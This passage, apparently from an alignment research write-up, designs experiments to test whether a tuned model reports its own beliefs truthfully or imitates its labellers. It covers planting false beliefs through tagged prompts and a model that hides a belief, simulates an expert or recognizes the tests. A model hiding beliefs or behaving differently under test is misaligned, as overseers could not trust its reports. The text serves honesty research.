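Researchers can also know what a model believes by giving it the belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept as true any statement that a prompt places inside a special tag. On new facts, the rate of belief was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. For tagged falsehoods, a measure of whether the model internally flags a statement as false was near zero in the trained models and high in the original model.

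An experimenter could use this method to give a model a false belief that no labeller shares, tune it on the labellers' answers, and see whether it reports the belief or the labellers' answer. Because the belief would be false, the experiment would test honesty but not accuracy. It would also show whether tuning had made the model hide a belief, with much less doubt that the model had held it, since the experimenter put it there.

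### What a pass would rule out

If all ten copies gave true answers on every case they understood, in all four kinds of prompt, the experimenters could conclude that the tuning hadn't produced a simulator of the clerks. But they couldn't rule out a simulator of an engineer who reads the whole log, because that engineer always gives the true answer. The last two rows of the prediction table are identical for this reason.

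To rule out that the model is simulating an engineer, the program would have to include facts that an engineer would miss. For example, it might make all the sensors from one factory read three degrees too low, so that a log peaking at 6°C means the box reached 9°C. No single record shows this, but a model trained on thousands of deliveries and later reports of spoiled vaccine might learn the pattern.

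| Labellers | What they miss | Who a model could still be simulating after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks with the front sheet | The log | An engineer who reads the log |
| Engineers with the whole record | The faulty sensors | An analyst with every record and good software |
| Analysts with every record | A pattern too faint for their methods | The experimenter who wrote the program |

This is the series of levels that Christiano and colleagues described, with a test at each one. The experimenter always knows the most, since someone has to have the correct answers. A model that passed at every level might be truthful, or it might be simulating someone who knows everything the program contains. The two kinds of model would be equally useful for questions about deliveries. They might give different answers about the heartburn drug, where nobody has the correct answer and the simulating model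 would have to decide what an imagined expert could know.

If copies tuned on the clerks' labels stayed truthful about the log, and copies tuned on the engineers' labels stayed truthful about the faulty sensors, it would still be reasonable to expect the same one level higher. That expectation could be wrong if the model recognized the tests, or if it represented the harder facts in a new way that its truthful reporting didn't extend to.

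A good result on deliveries might also not carry over to medicine. The delivery records are invented, so the model has seen no expert opinion about them that it could repeat, whereas its training text is full of doctors' advice. This makes it easier for the model to be honest about deliveries. A second version of the experiment could use real medical advice that trials have overturned, with labellers who learned the old advice. The trials would supply the correct answers, and the experimenters could check the model's knowledge by asking it to work out a trial's result from the trial data.

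A failure would be easier to interpret than a pass. If a copy could state the highest temperature in the log, understood the question, and still gave the clerk's answer on most of the 150 cases, it would be simulating the clerk or reading the answer off the front sheet. Neither would be truthful reporting, even if the copy had done well on tests of sycophancy.
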